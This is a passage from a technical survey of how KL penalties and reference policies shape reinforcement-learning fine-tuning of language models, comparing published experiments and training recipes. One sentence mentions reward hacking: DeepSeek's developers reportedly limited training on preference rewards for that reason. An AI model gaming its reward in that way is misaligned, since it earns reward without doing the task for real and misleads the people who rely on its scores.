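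On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 was 10.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 19.3% for its trained version and 18.4% for the mixture of the two. Borrowing a few tokens from the trained version therefore recovered about 90% of the gain, although each one also affected everything the base model wrote afterward. The mixture's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Other interventions show more precisely where the gain came from. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. Starting with "Alright" and then using the *base* model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the trained model's choices at those points. The trained model also used "Wait" often, but a simple rule that inserted the word after certain formulas cut pass@1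 to 4.5%. The gain apparently depended on where the model paused and on many ordinary choices of wording.

A separate run with hundreds of attempts per problem compared the three at larger *k*:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Mixture of tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

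The trained model's lead over the base model disappeared by k = 256, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture did better than either, perhaps because it kept more of the base model's variety. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7), though the second interval includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using just one of the two models for each response, chosen at a ratio that gave the same pass@1. That reached only 61.5% at k = 256, so combining the models within a response seems to matter. Each method gets the same number of attempts, but the mixture uses more computation because it runs both models at every step.

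The researchers say this doesn't prove that RLVR created solutions unavailable to the base model. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems by itself, and the test checked only final answers, so some successes at k = 256 could be lucky guesses. The result does weaken the case for judging what RLVR taught the model by its falling pass@k. A model can learn useful decisions and lose variety in the same training run, so its own pass@k understates what those decisions can contribute.

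*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar idea during training. An earlier RLVR-trained model replaces a token chosen by the current policy when the earlier model gives that token a much lower probability. The method does this for only one response in each group of 16, trains on that response only if its answer is correct, and stops making replacements after 60 steps. The paper reports higher accuracy and faster learning than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. But the earlier model started from the same base model, so its guidance came from earlier training rather than from a stronger teacher.

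### The penalty and the starting point

These experiments are easy to mistake for evidence about the KL penalty because the base model can play two roles in RLVR. It provides the starting weights, and therefore the first responses from which the policy learns. A frozen copy can also serve as the reference policy in a KL penalty. Setting the penalty coefficient β to zero removes only the second role.

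Yue and colleagues set β to zero when they compared the six algorithms, and DAPO omits the penalty by design. The objective in such runs gives rare answers their full reward and does not penalize moving away from the base model. If training still fails to reach those answers, the cause is sampling or how the network learns from its samples, which is a failure of search in the terms used earlier.

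The same team also tested GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 0.001. The penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The penalty on rare answers can hardly explain this drop, because such a small β rules out almost nothing, and Wu and colleagues proved that the best policy's pass@k should be at least as high as its reference's. The ablation therefore suggests that a penalty can interfere with training in ways that the formula for the best policy doesn't capture, though the team tried only one value of β.

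A cleaner test would separate the effect of the starting model from that of the reference model. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a few teacher solutions, then run RLVR from it twice, once with the original model as the reference and once with the fine-tuned one. If both policies learned the rare answers equally well, the starting model would explain the gain. If only the policy with the fine-tuned reference learned them, that would show that the original reference had been preventing it.

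### Resetting the reference

Liu and colleagues used a penalty with β = 0.0001 in their long training run and found that it helped keep the policy's entropy from collapsing. Later in training, progress sometimes stalled or the divergence from the reference suddenly jumped, so they reset the reference and continued. In one case, scores on programming problems dropped sharply and recovered after a reset.

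It may seem odd that so small a penalty could get in the way. One possible explanation is the estimate of the divergence that the team used. With ρ for the reference probability of a sampled output divided by the policy's probability, the estimate is

$$\rho - \log\rho - 1$$

If the policy produces something 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the estimate is about 992. Even at β = 0.0001, that adds a penalty of about 0.1. Such samples are rare, but they could produce sudden spikes.

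The run can't show how much replacing the reference helped. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of recent gradients, and between stages the team sometimes added data, changed the reward or doubled the number of responses per prompt. Isolating the effect would require several runs from the same checkpoint with the same settings, all with the optimizer cleared but only half with the reference replaced.

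### Combining two references

A full reset discards the old reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, instead penalize divergence from both the initial model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$. A weight α between 0 and 1 divides the penalty between them. They prove that this is the same as a single KL penalty toward the mixture

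$$\pi_{ref}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

As the policy improves, the mixture it is anchored to also gives more probability to good answers. Like exact resets, this can improve coverage but cannot extend support.

The formula also implies that if the reward stays fixed and every step finds its exact optimum, the policy approaches the optimal policy for a fixed reference $\pi_0$ with penalty coefficient αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, for example, the long-run pull toward $\pi_0$ is as weak as under a fixed penalty with coefficient 0.01. Exact resets would instead weaken that pull without limit.

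On a test of helpful dialogue, the policy trained with the combined penalty earned a mean reward of 9.52, compared with 9.07 for ordinary PPO, and a language-model judge preferred its responses to PPO's 58.5% of the time. It also earned more reward at a given divergence from the initial model, so being allowed to move further from that model doesn't fully explain the gain. However, the reward came from a model of human preferences, and the test doesn't show whether the policy reached answers that the initial model rarely gave.

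### A reference that corrects the policy

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) show the reference model a prompt and the policy's response, and ask it to fix mistakes in the response while changing as little as possible. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, they train the policy to imitate it. Otherwise the correction has no effect.

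With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reward plateaued under a fixed KL penalty, and training without any constraint eventually collapsed into bad output. With the corrections, reward kept rising even as the policy moved far from the initial model. However, the team chose settings that favored this contrast. They raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse, adjusted the penalty to stabilize it, and then reused those settings for their own method.

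They also trained a small programming model. Its average pass@1 over four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with DAPO and 33.0% with DAPO plus corrections. The settings listed for the DAPO baseline include a KL coefficient of 0.01, although DAPO normally has none, so the baseline may have been unusually constrained. The corrections also amount to extra attempts at each problem by a model that can see the first attempt and its score, and they increased training time by 48%. The gain may come as much from this extra search as from a better anchor.

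### Loosening the anchor, then distilling

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, divide training into two stages. They first collect 16 responses to each of 1,000 math problems and train on them far longer than usual, under a weak constraint. This produces a teacher that scores well but has drifted from the original. They then return to the original policy and train it under a tighter constraint, with a reward for each token *a* in context *s*:

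$$\hat A(s,a) = \log\frac{\pi_{teacher}(a\,|\,s)}{\pi_{old}(a\,|\,s)}$$

The reward is positive for tokens that the teacher made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The student becomes the starting policy for the next batch of problems. The table gives average accuracy on three math competitions for Qwen3-4B, which began at 67.9%.

| Training | Accuracy | Divergence from the initial model |
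|---|---|---|
| Two batches without distillation | 74.0% | 0.054 |
| Two batches with distillation | 73.6% | 0.026 |
| Three batches with distillation | 76.4% | 0.037 |

After two batches, distillation reached nearly the same accuracy as the first stage with half the divergence, so much of the first stage's drift was unnecessary for the task. When Chen and colleagues instead tightened the constraint on the first stage, they lowered its best accuracy without removing the unnecessary drift. A very strong penalty prevented any significant improvement.

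The divergences look small because they are averages per token. At 0.026 nats per token, a 10,000-token response adds up to 260 nats, while always giving a one-in-a-million answer requires only 13.8. So even the distilled policy can make particular long responses far more or less likely than they were at the start.

Both stages train on the same responses, all generated by the policy as it was before that batch. If all 16 attempts at a problem failed, neither stage had a correct solution to learn from. The results also measure average accuracy, not pass@k. They show that a weak anchor followed by a tighter one can make better use of successes the policy has already found, but not that it helps the policy find a first success on a problem it almost never solves.

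## What released systems and published training recipes show

Most of the controlled experiments used small models, short training runs or a single robot. Released systems are much larger, and their developers chose anchors to get the best result they could, so their choices are some evidence of what works at scale. They are weak evidence about causes, because two released models usually differ in size, data, reward and length of training as well as in the anchor. The leading closed laboratories don't publish their anchors at all, and *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, says that even published reports on reasoning models leave out key details. When its team first ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model.

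### How open recipes treat the reference

Developers of open models publish more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe two generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe large models from Chinese developers. The table compares their reinforcement learning stages with DAPO's.

| Recipe | KL coefficient β | Reference policy | Reason given |
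|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (January 2025) | 0.07 for the 7B model, 0.1 for the 13B | Presumably the model at the start of each stage | Chosen from a sweep of 0.03 to 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 0.001 | Replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability in long training |
| DAPO (March 2025) | None | None | Long-reasoning models move far from their starting point anyway |
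| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | None | None | Allows freer updates, with no over-optimization or instability |
| Kimi K2.5 (February 2026) | None, but a different penalty | The policy that generated the current responses | Limits drift and keeps long tasks with tools stable |
| GLM-5 (February 2026), agent training | None | None | Speeds up improvement |

By 2026, most of these recipes had dropped the fixed reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* nevertheless finds little consensus among leading open models on basic choices such as which objective to optimize.

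The coefficients are also hard to compare directly, because the effect of β depends on the size of the reward. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If one response in 16 is correct, that deviation is 0.24, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 4.1, and the penalty is about a quarter as strong relative to the reward as its coefficient suggests. DeepSeek-R1 uses this division, while Olmo 3 omits it.

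A fixed β is itself a simplification. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues, in their early work on human preferences, set a target for the divergence and let β adjust to reach it:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{target}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

Each update changes β by at most 2%. Runs with different random seeds then end up with about the same divergence, so they are easier to compare than runs that share only a coefficient.

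### Whether the reasons hold up

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained directly from the base model, went through 10,400 steps, or 26 intervals of 400. If every interval had reached its exact optimum, the pull toward the original model would have ended up as weak as under a fixed penalty with a β of about 0.00004. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so this anchor clearly left room for large changes. But a run with a fixed reference might have done equally well, since a β of 0.001 already constrains the model very little.

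*DAPO* gives an incomplete argument for dropping the KL penalty. It notes that a good policy ends up far from its starting point, so a strong penalty would limit performance. But a designer might accept that limit if the reward were unreliable. The stronger argument is that DAPO's reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, so there is less need for the penalty. *DAPO* also reports an ablation that adds five techniques one after another and raises the AIME score from 30% to 50%. Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of removing it.

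Comparing the two OLMo generations doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either, even though both come from the same developer. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did best with the largest penalty weight (β) tested, so an even larger one might have suited it better. Within a year the developers had removed the penalty altogether, but they had also switched to a variant of GRPO, responses of up to 32,000 tokens, and about 100,000 prompts that included coding and general chat.

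A stronger penalty may not make training stable. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a test in which training at β = 0.1 improved briefly and then became unstable. When β was raised, the divergence averaged over the policy's responses fell sharply, but the divergence averaged over the reference's responses fell much more slowly. This fits the earlier point that the usual penalty gives no direct signal about answers the policy has stopped producing.

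Learned rewards remain a problem without a strong anchor. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek's developers used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Anchors to the most recent policy

A policy trained without a fixed reference is still constrained. In training for agents, a model may take dozens of steps with tools before it gets a reward, and by then the copy that generated those steps may be several updates old. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Lambert reports that TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, showed no instability on tasks with fewer than five turns, but instability grew on tasks with more than ten. The danger in such training is that the model drifts from the policy that produced the data, and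 a penalty for moving away from the initial model doesn't directly address this.

For each token *a* in context *s*, *Kimi K2.5* subtracts

$$\tau\left(\log\frac{\pi(a\,|\,s)}{\pi_{old}(a\,|\,s)}\right)^2$$

where π_old is the policy that generated the response and τ sets the strength. Doubling a token's probability costs 0.48τ, and so does halving it. The recipe also ignores the gradient from any token whose probability has changed too much. In *GLM-5*, a similar rule does the whole job, and the developers also throw out responses that began under a policy that is too old.

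The formula for Kimi K2.5 contains no frozen reference, but its squared term acts much like a KL penalty whose reference moves with every round of sampling, because for small changes the term averages about twice the KL divergence. This is consistent with both of two descriptions of the Kimi models that seem to contradict each other. Lambert writes that the recipes from Kimi K2 to the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026) have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* counts Kimi's earlier methods among those that reset the reference implicitly.

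Such an anchor limits how fast a policy changes more than where it can end up. PPO and GRPO have a comparable limit called clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. *DAPO* points out that with the usual factor of 1.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the factor to 1.28. At those rates, a token that starts at one in a million needs about 72 rounds to reach 50% under the old limit and 54 under the new one. The token also has to appear in a sample before its probability can grow, so the gap in coverage still matters.

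GLM-5's training also includes a distillation stage with a much stricter anchor. The policy generates responses, and its only reward for each token is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's own, much as in the distillation method of Chen, Wang and Yan. On average, this reward equals the negative KL divergence from the teacher, so there is no task reward to outweigh the teacher's gaps or flaws. A recipe can therefore drop the KL penalty in one stage and still keep the model close to another model in a later stage.

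### What the starting model still determines

*Olmo 3* compares RLVR from two starting points, without a KL penalty in either case. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks and rose to 71.9 after 1,000 steps of RLVR. With DPO first, the model averaged 72.7 before RLVR and 74.1 after, so it finished about two points ahead. These are single runs, and the developers filtered the training problems separately for each starting model, but the result fits the earlier distinction between a model's role as the reference and its role as the source of the first responses.

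The same project found that the usefulness of data depends on how training uses it. Fine-tuning an SFT model on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5, perhaps because the answers were worse than those it had already learned from. Using the same answers in DPO, paired with answers from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, raised the average to 72.9. The policy could learn from the difference between two imperfect sources even though imitating the better one lowered its average.

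DeepSeek's developers skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. The model learned to reason well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, flaws that the reward for correct answers did not penalize. For R1, the developers began with thousands of conversational examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance.

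### Similar answers from released chat models

Surveys of released models look at outputs instead of recipes. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt from 20 models and counted how many differed enough from one another that a user would benefit from seeing each. They used 100 prompts written to invite varied answers and 1,000 from real conversations. The models' responses varied much less than those of human writers, and within a family, larger models often produced less varied responses than smaller ones.

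*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with each other, using 100 open-ended requests and 50 sampled responses per model. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between a model's own responses exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging about 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the responses described it as a river and most of the rest as a weaver.

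An anchor could preserve this kind of sameness, but it doesn't explain well why different models resemble each other. Each developer presumably anchors a policy to its own earlier model, so the policies would converge only if those references were already alike or the rewards pushed them in the same direction. Shared internet text, training data generated by the same few models and similar human preferences could all produce this convergence. The surveys can't separate these causes because they compare finished models. The stage-by-stage measurements of Olmo 3 described earlier are more informative. In those measurements, most of the Think model's loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

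### StarCraft and Go

The game-playing system AlphaStar is a clearer case of an anchor that helped. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, keeping a KL penalty toward the imitating policy throughout. The imitating policy ranked above 84% of human players and the final one above 99.8%, so the penalty did not hold AlphaStar to the level of its reference.

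The team also removed the human data in stages, in a simplified version of the game with one map and one matchup. Removing the KL term lowered playing strength, and training with no human data lowered it far more. StarCraft has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a strategy may pay off only after thousands of steps. A policy that starts from random play almost never finds a sensible order for constructing buildings and units. The anchor probably helped with this search problem by keeping the policy close to human strategies long enough for training to improve on them.

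AlphaGo Zero, a system for the board game Go, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, report that it started from random play and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but it played worse.

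Go is better suited to search. Both players see the whole board, there are at most 362 choices per turn, and every game of self-play produces a winner. The program also has the exact rules, so it can look ahead and use the results to correct its own policy. The two projects differ in too many ways to show which of these features made human data unnecessary, but together they show that a policy can exceed human level with or without a human reference.

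### Humanoid controllers trained on large collections

The closest counterpart to these large systems in robotics is the tracking policy in *SONIC*, which was trained on far more movement than earlier ones. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used 700 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames, over twice the length of BONES-SEED, the largest library in the earlier table. They also enlarged the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters. Tracking improved as they added data and computing power, and the policy could follow movements it had not trained on.

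This is good evidence that wide coverage lets one controller replace many specialized ones, but weaker evidence about missing skills. New recordings of familiar kinds of movement test whether the policy can interpolate between its examples. Tracking scores don't show whether it can find a movement that nobody supplies. When SONIC carries out a command such as walking in a given direction, a separate planner generates the movement for the policy to follow. The planner also learns from recorded movement, so a gap in those recordings would leave even a capable controller with nothing suitable to track.

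### Proofs that no one had written down

The clearest examples of models going beyond the finished answers in their training data now come from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimization tasks. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist on the conjecture, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. The training text could not have contained these proofs, though it may have covered many of their individual steps well. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, so the results don't show what a policy can achieve when it is trained to stay close to a fixed reference. The developers may have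 used a weak penalty, reset the reference many times or used no reference at all.
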